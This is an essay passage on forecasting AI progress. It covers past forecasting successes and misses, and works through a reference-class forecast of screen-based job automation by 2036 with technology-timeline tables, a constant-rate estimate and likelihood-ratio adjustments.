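AI forecasters have done better when they had something to measure. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, say that most attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective, but they give one exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It reached Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, reports a finding that AI predictions based on a model generally do better than those based on intuition. However,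 general intelligence has no agreed rating scale like the one for chess.

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests.

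Language models improved at many things at once, so those misses probably have the same cause and are closer to one surprise than to several. They are still a reason not to assume that cautious forecasts are safe. A forecaster who learned from the 1960s to discount optimistic predictions about AI would have done badly in the 2020s.

### A worked example

A forecaster who wants to use the history of technology properly starts by fixing the outcome and the date. She might ask whether, by the end of 2036, AI systems will be able to do at least 90% of the jobs that people do entirely on a screen as well as a typical worker does.

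Next she has to say which similarity matters, before she looks at how the cases turned out. AI systems can already attempt almost any job done on a computer, but they often do it badly. So her reference class is technologies that had a crude working version, and she wants to know how long people took to make each one good enough for ordinary use.

She takes her cases from a list of technology timelines that somebody published online around 2020. One advantage is that she didn't compile the list to suit her answer. But its compiler followed no particular method, so it probably includes too many famous successes, as most histories of technology do.

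Her rule excludes teleportation and space colonies, which exist only in stories. It also excludes the "driverless" car of 1925, because a man in the car behind was steering it by radio. Nuclear weapons are excluded because no crude version came before the first bomb. Two more entries drop out because they have no clear starting date. Eleven cases remain, including some that have failed so far.

| Technology | Crude working version | Good enough for ordinary use | Years of waiting |
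|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 1861 | 1955 | 94 |
| Contact lenses | 1888 | 1949 | 61 |
| Flying cars | 1926 | Not yet | 100 |
| Machines that read print | 1931 | 1974 | 43 |
| Speech recognition | 1952 | 2011 | 59 |
| Machine translation | 1954 | 2016 | 62 |
| Programs that write and converse | 1966 | 2022 | 56 |
| Virtual reality | 1968 | Not yet | 58 |
| Handheld phones | 1973 | 1992 | 19 |
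| Space tourism | 2001 | Not yet | 25 |
| Solar sails | 2010 | Not yet | 16 |

Filling in the third column takes some judgement. Weather forecasts improved so gradually that it's hard to say when they became good, and 1955 is just the year forecasters began to use computers routinely. If she chose 1990 instead, her answer would change by less than one percentage point.

Seven technologies arrived in a total of 593 years of waiting, which is about 1.2% a year. If we treat that as a constant rate, the chance of arrival within ten years is

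1 − e^(−10 × 7 / 593) ≈ 11%.

With only seven arrivals, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%.

Now she adjusts for what she knows about AI in particular. Systems are improving fast on measures that people chose in advance, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But fast progress doesn't always mean the goal is close. The vocabulary of speech recognition systems grew from 16 words in 1962 to 1,011 in 1976, doubling about every 2.3 years, but the systems took another 35 years to become good enough for ordinary use.

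She decides that the evidence is three times as likely if the answer to her question is yes as if it is no. This raises the odds from 0.125 to 0.375 and her forecast from 11% to 27%. The factor of three is her own judgement and can't be derived from the list.

Here is what happens if she keeps the same likelihood ratio but draws the class differently.

| Reference class | Arrivals | Years of waiting | Chance in ten years | After adjusting for AI |
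|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 7 | 593 | 11% | 27% |
| Only those that arrived | 7 | 394 | 16% | 37% |
| Only the four that handle language | 4 | 220 | 17% | 37% |
| Only the six physical devices | 2 | 279 | 7% | 18% |
| Countries that tried to build nuclear weapons | 9 | 506 | 16% | 37% |

Leaving out the failures is a plain mistake, and it adds ten points to her final forecast. Choosing between language programs and physical devices is harder. The language programs are more like AI, but there are only four of them, and they also include no failures.

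The analogy in the last row is based on a different similarity, that both efforts are large, determined projects. The compiler of the timelines counted 34 countries that had tried to get nuclear weapons. Excluding six whose histories are uncertain, 9 of 28 succeeded, after 14 years on average, and the rest gave up after about 20. But every country that started after 1945 knew that a bomb was possible, while nobody knows whether the present approach to AI can produce AGI.

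The arithmetic also assumes a constant rate, which ignores how long people have already been waiting. In this list, most of the arrivals came after around 60 years. If AI's crude version was ChatGPT in 2022, then 2036 is its fourteenth year, and none of the eleven technologies arrived between its fourth year and its fourteenth. If the crude version was ELIZA, the chatbot of 1966, the wait has lasted 60 years. Four of the technologies took at least that long, and two of those four arrived in the following decade. If the wait began with the first AI programs in 1956, it has lasted 70 years, and neither of the two technologies that took at least that long arrived in the next ten.

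So she could get 0%, 50% or 0% again by changing only the starting date. These figures rest on too few cases to deserve much trust, but someone who wanted a particular answer could present any of them as history. She should write down the starting date, along with the outcome and the class, before she counts.

Her likelihood ratio matters more than her choice of class. If she starts from all eleven cases and thinks the evidence about AI favours a yes by only 1.5 to 1, her forecast is 16%. If she thinks it favours a yes by 10 to 1, her forecast is 56%. Two people can accept every date in the first table and still differ by 40 percentage points, because one finds recent AI progress much more impressive than the other.
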